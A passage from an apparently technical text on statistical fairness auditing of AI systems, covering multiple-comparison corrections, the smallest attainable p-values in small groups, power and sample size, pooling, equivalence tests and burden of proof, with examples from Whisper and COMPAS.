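Some recent methods build the correction into the audit itself. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, compare each group's mean error with a target, usually the population average, instead of comparing groups in pairs, so ten groups require ten tests. The auditor sets a tolerance, the largest acceptable excess error, and flags the groups that exceed it (a later section discusses tests against a tolerance).

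For each group, their method uses the bootstrap to record how far the group's excess error moves from its original value. The median size of these movements, divided by 0.674, estimates the standard error, because half of the values in a normal curve lie within 0.674 standard deviations of the centre. The auditor subtracts the tolerance from the excess, divides by the standard error to get a z value, and converts that to a one-sided p-value. The auditor then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg method to all the groups' p-values.

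Cherian and Candès set a stricter standard for certifying that a group's results are acceptable than for flagging a group. A false certificate can hide harm, so they control the familywise error rate for certification, while they consider false discovery control sufficient for flags. Their certification method resamples the whole data set at once, so it accounts for overlap between groups and is less conservative than Bonferroni's correction. In small samples, its error rate can exceed the target. In one simulation with a target of 10%, the familywise error rate was 14.5% with 100 observations, 17% with 400 and 9.5% with 1,600, though these are rough estimates from 200 trials each.

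For flagging, they prove that the false discovery rate approaches its target level in large samples if the auditor knows the target error rate, rather than estimating it, and either the groups don't overlap or the outcome is yes/no. With yes/no outcomes, the p-values of overlapping groups have the positive dependence that the Benjamini-Hochberg method needs.

An intersectional audit of per-person word error rates meets neither condition, because young women are also part of "women" and a word error rate is not a yes/no outcome. Cherian and Candès expect the method to control false discoveries anyway. They tested it on census data by flagging groups for which a model's income predictions had high squared error. Over 1,000 trials at each sample size, the false discovery rate stayed well below the 10% target, even though the outcome was not yes/no and the target had to be estimated. They attribute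 this to how few groups are exactly at the tolerance, where false flags are most likely. An auditor who wants the proven guarantee could use a yes/no outcome instead, such as whether each person's error rate exceeds a fixed ceiling.

Cherian and Candès applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The data covered 6,781 people in about 50 groups defined by race, sex, age and their combinations. They looked for groups whose false-positive rate (the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the tool labeled high-risk) was more than 5 percentage points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. The flagged groups included younger African American defendants and nearly every group of people under 25. Earlier analyses had focused on race, but this wider search suggests that the problem also affects young defendants generally.

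Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, use empirical likelihood to calculate the p-values without resampling. The method measures how much the auditor would have to reweight the people in a sample to make the group's mean equal a hypothesised value. The more uneven the weights have to be, the stronger the evidence against that value.

The five people in the first section have error rates of 4%, 5%, 5%, 6% and 40%, with a mean of 12%. The auditor wants to test whether the true mean could be 8%. Each person starts with a weight of 20%. The test then finds the weights that have the largest product while giving a mean of 8%. The person at 40% gets a weight of 8.6%, and the others get between 21.8% and 23.9%. The test statistic is −2 times the logarithm of the ratio of this product to the product of the equal weights, or 0.62. Under the null hypothesis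 it roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.43. Five people are far too few for this approximation, so the example shows only the mechanics. The auditor doesn't have to estimate a variance, and the confidence interval can be asymmetrical, which suits skewed error rates.

Tang and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Hochberg method to the groups' p-values. Their theorem guarantees that this controls the false discovery rate in large samples when the groups don't overlap and the target is known. In 2,000 simulated audits per setting, the false discovery rate never exceeded 1.6%, against a nominal level of 5%. But each simulated audit had only two groups, so the simulations provide little evidence about how the method behaves with dozens.

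They also tried the method on COMPAS, measuring how often defendants labeled high-risk went on to reoffend. They flagged African American men under 25, for whom a high-risk label was correct more often than for white defendants. They also flagged women under 25 and white defendants over 45, for whom it was correct less often than the overall average. Some of the groups overlap, so the researchers' own theorem doesn't cover this analysis. Cherian and Candès's result for yes/no outcomes comes closer to covering it, though the researchers had to estimate the target from the same data.

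In a follow-up, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) separate formal findings from early warnings. For formal findings, they keep a strict test combined with the Benjamini-Hochberg method. For early warnings, they offer more sensitive tests, accepting extra false alarms for groups whose gap is exactly at the tolerance. With their suggested settings, the most sensitive test flags such a group about 12.6% of the time in large samples, instead of 5%. They caution against treating a warning as proof of a violation.

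## Can a gap affecting a very small group reach significance?

It can, provided the comparison group is large enough. The exact Mann-Whitney p-value is the share of relabellings at least as extreme as the real one, so it has a floor. The most extreme outcome is complete separation, where everyone in one group has a higher error rate than everyone in the other. Without ties, only two relabellings produce it, one in each direction. With n₁ people in one group and n₂ in the other, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

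2 ÷ [(n₁ + n₂)! / (n₁! × n₂!)]

The expression in brackets is the number of ways to split the people into groups of those sizes. With three people in each group, there are 20 ways, which gives 2/20 = 0.10. Four in each group gives 2/70 = 0.029, and six in each gives 2/924 = 0.0022. GraphPad's *How the Mann-Whitney test works* warns that with seven or fewer people in total, the p-value always exceeds 0.05.

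An audit of ten groups has 45 pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/45, or 0.0011. If each group has six people, no pair can reach it, because the smallest p-value an exact two-sided Mann-Whitney test can give is 0.00216. Even if the system transcribed one group perfectly and got every word wrong for another, the gap would not be significant. Holm's method gives the same answer because its first step uses the same threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can find significant gaps if two of the 45 pairs are completely separated, because both p-values of 0.00216 are then just under its second threshold of 0.00222.

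Four people against a hundred can split in about 4.6 million ways, so their smallest p-value is far below 0.0011.

### Exact and approximate p-values

The normal approximation also has a smallest possible p-value, but a different one. This table gives the p-value for complete separation under each method, with the continuity correction applied to the approximation.

| Group sizes | Exact | Normal approximation |
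|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 0.10 | 0.081 |
| 4 against 4 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| 6 against 6 | 0.0022 | 0.0051 |
| 7 against 7 | 0.0006 | 0.0022 |
| 3 against 100 | 0.00001 | 0.0034 |
| 4 against 100 | 0.0000004 | 0.0007 |

At a threshold of 0.0011, comparisons of seven people against seven or three against a hundred can be significant only with the exact calculation, not the normal approximation. Enlarging the comparison group doesn't solve this, because even with complete separation z only approaches √(3n), where n is the size of the small group. For three people that limit is 3, so the approximate p-value never falls below 0.0027. The approximation can also give a p-value that is too small. Without the continuity correction, three against three gives 0.0495, which is significant at the 0.05 level, but the exact p-value is 0.10.

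By default, SciPy uses the exact method if either group has eight or fewer people and there are no ties, while R uses it only if both groups have fewer than 50 people. If four people are compared with a hundred and the two groups' values don't overlap, SciPy gives a p-value of 0.0000004 and R gives 0.0007. R users can request the exact method, which becomes slow only with several thousand people.

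Ties can also raise the smallest p-value a test can reach. Suppose a system transcribes eight of twelve people perfectly, and the audit compares two groups of six. The most extreme outcome puts all four people with errors in the same group, and 28 relabellings do this for each group. By the counting method that Sills describes for tied data, the smallest p-value is 56/924, or 0.061, so the test cannot reach significance even at 0.05.

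The t-test has no such minimum p-value. If three people have error rates of 5.0%, 5.1% and 5.2% and three others have 8.0%, 8.1% and 8.2%, the Welch test gives a p-value of about 0.000003. The exact Mann-Whitney test gives 0.10, and so does a permutation test on the means. The t-test's smaller p-value comes entirely from the assumption that the means are roughly normal, which data from six people can't confirm.

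### Another small group, the largest group or everyone else?

An audit of 200 people might have ten groups, the largest with 100 people and one with four. The choice of comparison group changes both the smallest p-value the group of four can reach and the number of tests.

| The four people compared with | Tests in the audit | Bonferroni threshold | Smallest exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of four | 45 | 0.0011 | 0.029 |
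| The largest group | 9 | 0.0056 | 0.0000004 |
| Everyone else | 10 | 0.0050 | 0.00000003 |

Significance is possible in the last two designs, but only with a very large gap. Against the largest group, the four people need a probabilistic index of about 0.88, meaning that each must on average have a higher error rate than about 88 of its 100 members. The requirement is almost the same against everyone else, even though that comparison group is nearly twice as large. This is because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the four people once the comparison group is large.

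A larger comparison group only partly makes up for a very small group. By Noether's formula, a single test needs 59 people per group to detect an index of 0.65. The smaller group still needs 32 people if the comparison group is ten times as large, and 29 if the comparison group is unlimited.

The formula also fails for very small groups. For two groups of six, a threshold of 0.0011 and a true index of 0.95, it implies about 29% power, although no result could be significant. Mollan, Trumble and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Power of the Rank-Sum Test for a Continuous Variable*, found the formula inaccurate for small samples. They recommend simulating many data sets with the chosen index and counting how often the exact test is significant.

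The choice of comparison group affects more than power. Comparing against the largest group treats the majority as the norm, and comparing against everyone else understates the gap if many of them also have high error rates. Comparing two small groups directly avoids both problems but will rarely detect a difference.

A large comparison group can make weak evidence look strong. If one person has the highest error rate among 40 people, a two-sided exact test of that person against the other 39 gives a p-value of 2/40, or 0.05. That p-value is correct, but it gives no information about the rest of that person's group. With group sizes as lopsided as four and a hundred, unequal spread also inflates the Mann-Whitney test's false positive rate, and the Brunner-Munzel test's approximation needs about ten people per group. A significant result for four people is a good reason to recruit more people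 from their group, but it is not enough to support a general claim about the group.

### How many people does an audit need?

To have a reasonable chance of finding a gap, an audit needs many more people than the smallest attainable p-value requires. By the formula of Herron and colleagues, detecting a 10-point gap in WER with 80% power takes about 35 people per group in a two-sided test, if the standard deviation between speakers is 15 points. The one-sided test that they describe takes about 28, but an auditor who doesn't know in advance which group does worse should use 35. A Bonferroni correction for 45 tests raises that to about 76. With only six people per group, the gap would have to be about 24 points for 80% power in a single uncorrected two-sided test.

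More recordings per person can't replace more people, because they reduce only the random error in each person's measured rate, not the differences between people. The table shows how many people per group the 10-point gap requires if the average error rate is 20% and the system gets each word right or wrong independently.

| Words per person | Standard deviation of measured rates | People per group |
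|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.6 points | 60 |
| 50 | 16.0 points | 40 |
| 500 | 15.1 points | 36 |
| Unlimited | 15.0 points | 35 |

Recording 50 words per person instead of 10 reduces the number of people needed in each group by 20, but going from 500 words to any larger number reduces it by at most one. Real errors come in clusters, so auditors need somewhat more speech than these figures suggest before the number of people needed stops falling. Extra recordings also don't change the smallest attainable p-value, because 12 people can be assigned to two demographic groups of six in only 924 ways.

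### The resolution limit for yes/no outcomes

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) work out how the smallest detectable disparity depends on group size for yes/no decisions, such as whether a model predicts that someone will repay a loan. They compare each group's rate of unfavourable decisions with everyone else's. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls the smallest disparity detectable in a group of a given size the resolution limit.

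Their procedure chooses a method by counting the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a z-test based on the normal curve. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (a distribution describing which rates are plausible before seeing the data) and updates it with the counts. This gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true gap with 95% probability if the prior is right. The procedure flags the group if that interval excludes zero.

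| Unfavourable decisions overall | What it takes to flag a group as disadvantaged |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 of 10 people |
| 40% | 8 of 10 people |
| 50% | 9 of 10 people |
| 90% | 35 of 35 people |

If 90% of decisions overall are unfavourable, a group of fewer than 35 people cannot show a statistically significant disadvantage, even if every decision about its members is unfavourable. This is because a group of 35 facing the same 90% rate has about a 2.5% chance of receiving only unfavourable decisions, and smaller groups have a higher chance. Ferrara and colleagues call this the "no-power" zone.

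The boundary is somewhat too lenient for small groups because the default prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, which pulls a small group's estimate towards 50%. If everyone else has a known rate of 30%, a fairly treated group of ten will have six or more unfavourable decisions 4.7% of the time and none 2.8% of the time. The procedure flags both outcomes, so its false-positive rate is about 7.6% instead of 5%. The problem matters more for accurate systems. If the error rate is 5%, two errors among ten people are enough for a flag, and a fairly treated group has two or more 8.6% of the time.

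Still, the Bayesian interval is much safer than the normal approximation in tiny groups. In census data on income, one group consisted of two girls under 18. The normal approximation put the gap in favourable predictions between −0.204 and −0.192, an interval only about one percentage point wide, because the estimated variance within a group is zero when both people in it get the same decision. A bootstrap gave the same interval. The Bayesian interval ran from −0.190 to 0.488 with the default prior, and from −0.240 to 0.014 with one of the priors based on the training data. For a group of 210 people, the choice of prior moved the ends of the interval by at most 1.3 percentage points.

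### Large gaps with weak evidence in KAISEN

The clinical benchmark *KAISEN* shows how group size can distort a ranking of gaps. Its patients are simulated, with 12,000 for each of 16 diseases, so its results are evidence about how an audit behaves, not about how any hospital treats people. It measures the largest difference between any two groups in either the true-positive rate (the share of ill patients whom the model flags) or the false-positive rate.

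The largest gap, averaging 0.703, was between combinations of race and insurance. The smallest groups in the three combined categories had 30 to 45 patients, few of whom were ill. The smallest group defined by race and insurance had three ill patients on average, so its true-positive rate could take few values other than 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The gap needed for 80% power was 1.02, more than the largest possible gap of 1. The combined categories also had 8 to 14 groups each, and the largest difference among many noisy estimates tends to be large even if the true rates are equal. *KAISEN* did not test the combined categories, so the largest gaps in the benchmark have the weakest evidence.

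Among the 15 single attributes that it did test, size and significance also came apart:

| Attribute | Average gap | Ill patients in smallest group | Gap needed for 80% power | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.274 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.185 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.113 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

The rank correlation between an attribute's gap and the number of diseases in which the gap was significant was 0.56. When the researchers divided each gap by the gap needed for 80% power, the correlation rose to 0.78. For 12 of the 15 attributes, the observed gap was smaller than the gap needed for 80% power.

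That label is crude, because seven of those 12 attributes were significant in all 16 diseases. One likely reason is that the researchers calculated the needed gap from the smallest group, while the largest gap may be between two larger groups. The ratio is useful for ranking attributes by how well the data can resolve them, but it can't replace a test.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found a similar pattern when comparing two kinds of clinical model across patient subgroups. Only 57 of 156 subgroups had adequate power, and the largest subgroup estimate was substantially uncertain.

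### Merging groups and setting minimum sizes

Merging groups raises the number of people per test and reduces the number of tests. Herron and colleagues accept an "other" category when the alternative is to say nothing about its members, though they warn that it erases differences between them. If a system gets 30% of words wrong for one group of six and 10% for another, the merged group has a rate of 20%, which describes neither. Merging is easiest to defend when researchers have reason to expect similar results beforehand, as with neighbouring age bands in middle age, when voices change little. Merged groups can still be too small. In the Fair-speech re-analysis, many first languages remained too rare for firm conclusions even after the researchers had merged the uncommon ones.

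A minimum group size prevents auditors from publishing noise, but it can remove a large part of the audit. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 5,000 diabetes patients. The data include 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. Of the 32 groups formed by gender, age and ethnicity, eight have fewer than ten people, and a minimum of 25 would drop nearly half. A reader who saw only the remaining groups could easily assume that the audit had found no problem in the missing ones.

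The minimum group size should not depend on the observed gap. Herron and colleagues list the best- and worst-served combinations of attributes in Fair-speech that have enough speakers by their formula. That formula requires only four people for a 30-point gap, so a tiny group can qualify if chance makes its gap large. For Whisper, the worst-served combination was a subgroup of Native Hawaiian speakers, although Native Hawaiians as a whole had much lower error rates than Black speakers. The researchers warn that this analysis carries a heightened risk of wrong conclusions.

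Labelling a small group's result inconclusive is better than deleting the group. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company audits its own software for deciding whether an insurer should approve treatment in advance, and calls a comparison inconclusive if the test has less than 80% power to detect the smallest gap it considers important.

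### Pooling information across groups

Hierarchical and other pooling methods keep every group and use data from related groups to help estimate its error rate. Herlihy and colleagues model each group's error rate using effects for single attributes and for their combinations. A penalty shrinks effects that the data support only weakly. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 draws partly on data from other women, other people over 80 and other Hispanic patients. With enough data, the model can still recover the group's own average.

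Empirical Bayes, a simpler method, shows the cost. It gives a group's own average a weight of

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

and the remaining weight to the rate predicted from other groups. Here σ is the standard deviation between people, n is the size of the group, and τ is how far groups' true rates typically lie from the prediction. Let σ be 15 points and τ be 5. If four people average 30% and the prediction is 15%, the weight is 0.31 and the pooled estimate is 19.6%. With 40 people averaging 30%, it would be 27.2%.

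Pooling is likely to improve accuracy across many groups, since very high average error rates in groups of four are partly due to chance. Herlihy and colleagues found their own method considerably more accurate than separate averages, especially for small groups. But if the system really gets 30% of words wrong for the group of four, pooling hides two thirds of the gap. This is most likely when a disadvantage affects only a particular combination of attributes, which is what an intersectional audit is meant to find. Auditors should publish the raw average and the group size beside the pooled estimate.

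The method also requires independent observations. In Herlihy and colleagues' speech example, the observations are audio snippets, and several can come from one speaker, so an auditor should pool per-person error rates instead.

### Intervals without a test

Reporting a confidence interval for every group avoids a misleading yes-or-no answer and shows how uncertain the estimates from small samples are, but it doesn't remove the problem of multiple comparisons. With 45 intervals at the 95% level, an average of 2.25 will miss the true gap, and readers will notice the ones that exclude zero.

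Tiny samples also limit confidence intervals. With three people in each group, the widest exact rank-based interval runs from the smallest to the largest of the nine pairwise differences and has 90% confidence, so a 95% interval is impossible. In such cases, R prints a warning and substitutes an interval with lower confidence.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) scores each gap by its significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. A gap of 12 points scores 3 if its interval runs from 3 to 21, and zero if it runs from −6 to 30. This keeps noise out of the score, but a group whose interval includes zero counts the same as a group with no gap. The paper proposes averaging the score over all groups, so a developer could improve the average by testing fewer people, which widens the intervals. Anyone using the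 score should also report how many groups have intervals too wide to detect a gap that matters.

### Recruiting more people

Only new participants from the group add information about it, and auditors can recruit them directly instead of enlarging the whole sample. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample needs about 3,500 people to include 35 members, while targeted recruitment needs only those 35. However, people who are easy to reach, such as members of one community organisation, may differ from the rest of the group.

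Herron and colleagues describe collecting such data as expensive and ethically difficult. One collection they cite deliberately excludes children, and some countries forbid the analysis of ethnic minorities. They suggest that synthetic voices might help, since software could generate two recordings that differ only in a chosen characteristic, such as accent. That would isolate the characteristic's effect, but the result would depend on how faithfully the software reproduces real people's speech.

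An auditor whose first result narrowly misses significance should treat that sample as a pilot, fix the group, the comparison and the sample size, and then test only new participants. Adding people to the original sample and retesting until the p-value falls below the threshold raises the chance of a false positive. The new test needs no correction for the 45 comparisons in the first audit, so detecting a gap of 10 points requires about 35 people per group instead of 76.

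## Does a significance test show whether a system is fair?

A significance test checks whether chance could easily explain a gap. Fairness also depends on how large the gap is and how much inequality people are willing to accept. In *Everyone deserves their voice to be heard*, Raes, Lensink and Pechenizkiy (2024) assessed significance and fairness separately when they audited Whisper on Dutch speech, and often got different answers.

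### An audit with two verdicts

Raes and colleagues tested five sizes of Whisper on two collections of recordings. One was the Dutch part of Common Voice, in which volunteers read single sentences aloud. They used 9,588 of its recordings from 133 women and 40,828 from 502 men. The other was almost 37 hours of programmes from the Dutch public broadcaster NPO, made up of 62 television shows and four radio shows. The researchers inferred the broadcast speakers' gender from clues such as their names.

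They calculated one word error rate per speaker, giving longer recordings more weight. They checked these rates for normality and equal variances, and planned to use a t-test if the data passed and an alternative such as the Mann-Whitney test if not (an earlier section covers the problems with choosing a test this way). They called a significant gap "predictive bias".

A separate rule, WER parity, judged the size of the gap. The WER of the worse-served gender may be at most 25% higher than that of the better-served one:

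max(WER of men, WER of women) / min(WER of men, WER of women) ≤ 1.25

One passage in the paper reverses the rule and treats a ratio within the limit as unfair, but the formula and the results tables follow the version above.

These are the results for Common Voice:

| Whisper model | Women | Men | Men minus women | Higher rate / lower rate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 51.4% | 49.8% | −1.6 points | 1.03 | No |
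| Base | 34.0% | 35.1% | 1.1 points | 1.03 | No |
| Small | 15.4% | 16.3% | 0.9 points | 1.06 | No |
| Medium | 7.9% | 8.8% | 0.9 points | 1.11 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Large | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.7 points | 1.10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |

All five models satisfy the 25% rule. Raes and colleagues conclude that larger models are more biased, which is true if we go by significance or by the ratio, but the gap in percentage points shrank as the models grew. The small and medium models have the same gap of 0.9 points on the same 635 people, but only the medium model's gap is significant, probably because its error rates vary less from person to person.

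On the broadcasts, the medium model had a WER of 22.3% for women and 28.2% for men. That is a ratio of 1.26, which breaks the rule, but the gap was not significant. Raes and colleagues report 20 such results, one for each model on formal television, informal television, radio and all the programmes together:

| | Within the 25% rule | Breaks the 25% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Significant gap | 4 | 3 |
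| No significant gap | 6 | 7 |

The two verdicts differ in 11 of the 20 results. The most striking pair is from Radio, where the medium model's WER was 33.1% for men and 20.6% for women, a gap of 12.5 points that was not significant. The large model did much worse for both groups, and its smaller gap of 8.6 points (80.3% against 71.7%) was significant (p < 0.001). Both models transcribed the same speakers, so the number of speakers can't explain why only the smaller gap was significant.

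Part of the explanation may be that the rule and the test use different figures. The published WERs weight speakers by how much they said, but the test uses one rate per speaker. A few talkative men with high error rates could raise the men's published figure without affecting the test much. The paper doesn't report how many speakers the broadcasts contain, so readers can't judge how much power the tests had.

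### What to report beside the p-value

The Welch t-test divides the gap by its standard error, which depends on the spread of the error rates and the number of people in each group. Suppose group B's mean error rate is 1 point higher than group A's, and rates in both groups have a standard deviation of 10 points. For this same 1-point gap, the p-value is about 0.62 with 50 people per group, 0.05 with 770, and below 0.000001 with 5,000. With the same standard deviation, a 6-point gap with 15 people per group gives a p-value of about 0.11. An auditor who ranked systems from smallest p-value to largest would therefore put the 1-point gap in the largest sample far ahead of the 6-point gap.

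An audit should therefore report the gap in means and the probabilistic index, each with its confidence interval, alongside the p-value. It should also report each group's error rate, because a 1-point gap means something different when error rates are near 2% than when they are near 40%.

Suppose an audit covers 80 people in group A, with a mean error rate of 9% and a standard deviation of 6 points, and 40 people in group B, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 8 points. The gap is 1 point, with a standard error of √(6²/80 + 8²/40) = 1.43 points. The Welch test gives a p-value of 0.49, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −1.9 to 3.9 points. A true gap of 2 points fits the data as well as no gap, since both are 1 point from the estimate, and a gap of 3.9 points is barely compatible with the data.

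As with Muller and Roberts's six speakers, a large p-value doesn't show that the groups are equal. If the true gap is 10 points and the standard deviation is 15, a t-test with ten people per group misses the gap about 70% of the time. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang and colleagues nevertheless issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever their confidence interval includes zero. Testing fewer people widens the interval, which makes an unfair system more likely to receive a certificate.

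### Testing whether a gap is small enough

An auditor who wants evidence that a gap is small has to make "the gap is too large" the null hypothesis and then try to reject it. A non-inferiority test checks one direction, that group B is not served worse than group A by more than the tolerance. An equivalence test checks both directions. For means, the non-inferiority test has four steps:

1. Choose the tolerance Δ before seeing the data, for example 3 percentage points.
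2. Take as the null hypothesis that group B's mean error rate is higher than group A's by Δ or more.
3. Calculate the observed gap d and its standard error as for the Welch test, then t = (Δ − d) / standard error.
4. Find the probability of a t value at least this large if the true gap were exactly Δ. If it is 0.05 or less, declare the gap within the tolerance.

In the example, t = (3 − 1)/1.43 = 1.40 and the p-value is 0.08, so the audit hasn't shown that the gap is within 3 points. The ordinary test didn't show that there is a gap either, so the result is inconclusive.

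To test for equivalence, the auditor repeats the calculation in the other direction with t = (d + Δ) / standard error, which here gives 2.79 and a p-value of 0.003. The auditor declares equivalence only if both p-values are 0.05 or less. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests, or TOST, and Raes and colleagues compare their 25% rule with it. Running two tests requires no correction, because both must succeed and the true gap can't be beyond the tolerance in both directions at once.

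A confidence interval leads to the same conclusion with less arithmetic. Each test allows a 5% error in one direction, so the matching interval is 90%, which leaves out 5% at each end. The gap is equivalent to zero if the whole interval lies between −Δ and Δ, and non-inferior if the upper end is below Δ. In the example, the 90% interval is 1 ± 1.67 × 1.43, or −1.4 to 3.4 points. It extends past the margin of 3, so it meets neither condition.

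The test for the probabilistic index works the same way. The auditor chooses limits around 0.5, such as 0.40 and 0.60, and calculates the index and its standard error with the Brunner-Munzel formula. The 90% interval has to lie inside the limits. Suppose the index in the example is 0.53 and both variances in the formula are 1/12, their value when two groups have identical distributions. The standard error is then √(1/960 + 1/480) = 0.056. The table also gives the results for twice as many people with the same means, spreads and index.

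| | 80 and 40 people | 160 and 80 people |
|---|---|---|
| Welch p-value, null hypothesis of no gap | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Gap in means, 90% interval | −1.4 to 3.4 points | −0.7 to 2.7 points |
| Is the gap within 3 points? | Inconclusive | Yes |
| Probabilistic index, 90% interval | 0.437 to 0.623 | 0.465 to 0.595 |
| Is the index within 0.40 and 0.60? | Inconclusive | Yes |

For small groups or values near 0 or 1, the interval of Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner is a better choice because it can't extend past those limits.

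In a fairness audit, an equivalence test on the index alone can miss a severe failure. In the earlier example of a system that fails completely for one person in ten in group B, the mean gap is 9.5 points but the index is only 0.55. With about 400 people per group, an auditor using limits of 0.40 and 0.60 would have an 80% chance of declaring the groups equivalent, and a larger sample would raise that chance. The auditor should therefore use the mean to judge whether the gap is tolerable.

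The 25% rule can also become a proper test. Raes and colleagues apply it to the observed ratio as if there were no sampling error. In the worked example the observed ratio is 10/9 = 1.11, which satisfies the rule. To test whether the true ratio is below 1.25, the auditor calculates

t = (1.25 × mean of A − mean of B) / √(1.25² × s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

where s is the standard deviation in each group and n the number of people. This gives 1.25/1.52 = 0.82 and a p-value of 0.21. A sample ratio of 1.11 from 120 people is therefore weak evidence that the system satisfies the rule.

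These tests certify gaps as tolerable too often when error rates are skewed and one group is much smaller than the other, which is common. The small group's sample may contain none of its rare, very high rates, which makes the gap look smaller and more precisely measured than it is. For 50 people against 500 with exponentially distributed error rates, the skewness correction used earlier implies that a test at the 0.05 level would certify a gap exactly at the tolerance about 8% of the time. The bootstrap t interval largely removes this problem.

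### Who has to prove what?

The choice of null hypothesis determines who benefits from weak evidence. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the standard deviation is 15. An auditor could test the null hypothesis that there is no gap, that the gap is within the tolerance, or that it is beyond the tolerance. Under the first two, the system passes unless the test is significant, but under the third it passes only if the test is significant. The table gives the chance that a system passes, using the normal approximation and a significance threshold of 0.05.

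| Null hypothesis | True gap | 20 people per group | 100 per group | 400 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 2 points (tolerable) | 93% | 84% | 53% |
| No gap | 10 points (intolerable) | 44% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Gap of 5 points or less | 2 points | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Gap of 5 points or less | 10 points | 72% | 24% | under 1% |
| Gap of 5 points or more | 2 points | 16% | 41% | 88% |
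| Gap of 5 points or more | 10 points | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

With 20 people per group, a system whose gap is twice the tolerance has a 44% chance of passing if the null hypothesis is no gap, and a 72% chance if the null hypothesis is a gap within the tolerance. If the null hypothesis is an intolerable gap, which the developer has to disprove, the chance is under 1%, but a tolerable system then fails 84% of the time because the audit is too small. With 400 people per group, the test of no gap fails almost half of the systems with a tolerable gap of 2 points, because it tests for any gap, including tolerable ones.

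Correcting for many comparisons makes the null hypothesis harder to reject, as small samples do. If the auditor runs 45 tests with a null hypothesis of no gap, a Bonferroni correction raises the intolerable system's chance of passing any given test with 20 people per group from 44% to 88%. If the null hypothesis is an intolerable gap and the auditor certifies each pair of groups separately, the same correction lowers the tolerable system's chance of passing any given test with 400 people per group from 88% to 41%.

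An auditor who gives only one certificate for the whole system doesn't need the correction. The auditor can grant it wrongly only by rejecting the null hypothesis for a group whose gap really is intolerable, which happens at most 5% of the time. But a good system has to pass every test. If ten independent tests each had an 88% chance of passing, the system would pass all ten only 28% of the time.

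In their October 2026 work on tolerance-based auditing, Tang and colleagues require the auditor to show that a group's gap exceeds the tolerance, because falsely declaring a violation can harm the organisation concerned. Their null hypothesis is that the gap is between zero and the tolerance. Their strict test is calibrated to falsely declare a violation 5% of the time when the gap is exactly at the tolerance, the case hardest to distinguish from a violation. False declarations become rarer the further the gap is below the tolerance. The test also gives a lower bound on the gap. If the bound is above the tolerance, the auditor declares a violation. If it is between zero and the tolerance, there is evidence of a gap but not of an unacceptable one.

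They compared this test with a one-sided t-test and with their more sensitive screening tests, introduced in the section on many comparisons. For single groups, they drew 30 to 1,000 observations from normal, heavy-tailed and skewed distributions, 2,000 times per setting. The strict test had more power than the t-test on small and moderate samples of skewed data. They then simulated whole audits by dividing 1,000 observations among 26 groups, about 38 in each. They set the tolerance at 0.25 and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%.

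| | Strict test | t-test | Most sensitive screening test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group exactly at the tolerance, normal data: audits with a false flag | 5% | 3% | 90% |
| Every group exactly at the tolerance, exponential data: audits with a false flag | 5% | 0% | 85% |
| Every group 0.25 above the tolerance, normal data: groups found | 29% | 25% | 59% |
| Every group 0.10 above the tolerance, exponential data: groups found | 60% | 28% | 69% |

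Each figure comes from only 100 simulated audits, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 60% and 28% is too large to be noise. On skewed data, the t-test made no false flags but missed most of the violations. For an auditor who has to prove a violation from skewed error rates, the strict test seems clearly better.

The sensitive screening test is hard to use with many groups. In simulated audits on normal data with no gap in any of the 26 groups, it still flagged at least one group 30% of the time. Tang and colleagues do not claim that it controls false flags in this setting.

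They also applied the strict test to COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. A high-risk label was correct more often for African American defendants than for white defendants, and the 90% lower bound on the difference was 2.51 points. An auditor would declare a violation with a tolerance of 1 point but not with a tolerance of 3 points. The earlier bootstrap method of Cherian and Candès gave a lower bound of 1.87 points on the same comparison, so with a tolerance of 2 points the result would depend on the method.

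Tang and colleagues largely leave the opposite null hypothesis, that the gap is intolerable, for future work, and describe a powerful screening test for it as technically challenging. The ordinary non-inferiority test can already be used for certification, but it requires many people. With a standard deviation of 15 points and no true gap, 80% power requires 28 people per group if the tolerance is 10 points and 112 if it is 5. If the true gap is 2 points and the tolerance is 5, it requires about 310 per group.

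The burden of proof should probably depend on the claim. A regulator who wants to fine a company should have to prove that the gap in error rates exceeds the tolerance. A company that advertises its system as fair should have to prove that the gap is within the tolerance, since it makes the claim and can pay for a larger sample. An independent auditor can avoid taking either side by publishing the confidence interval with the tolerance marked on it and giving one of three verdicts: beyond the tolerance if the whole interval is above it, within the tolerance if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise.

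### Where the tolerance comes from

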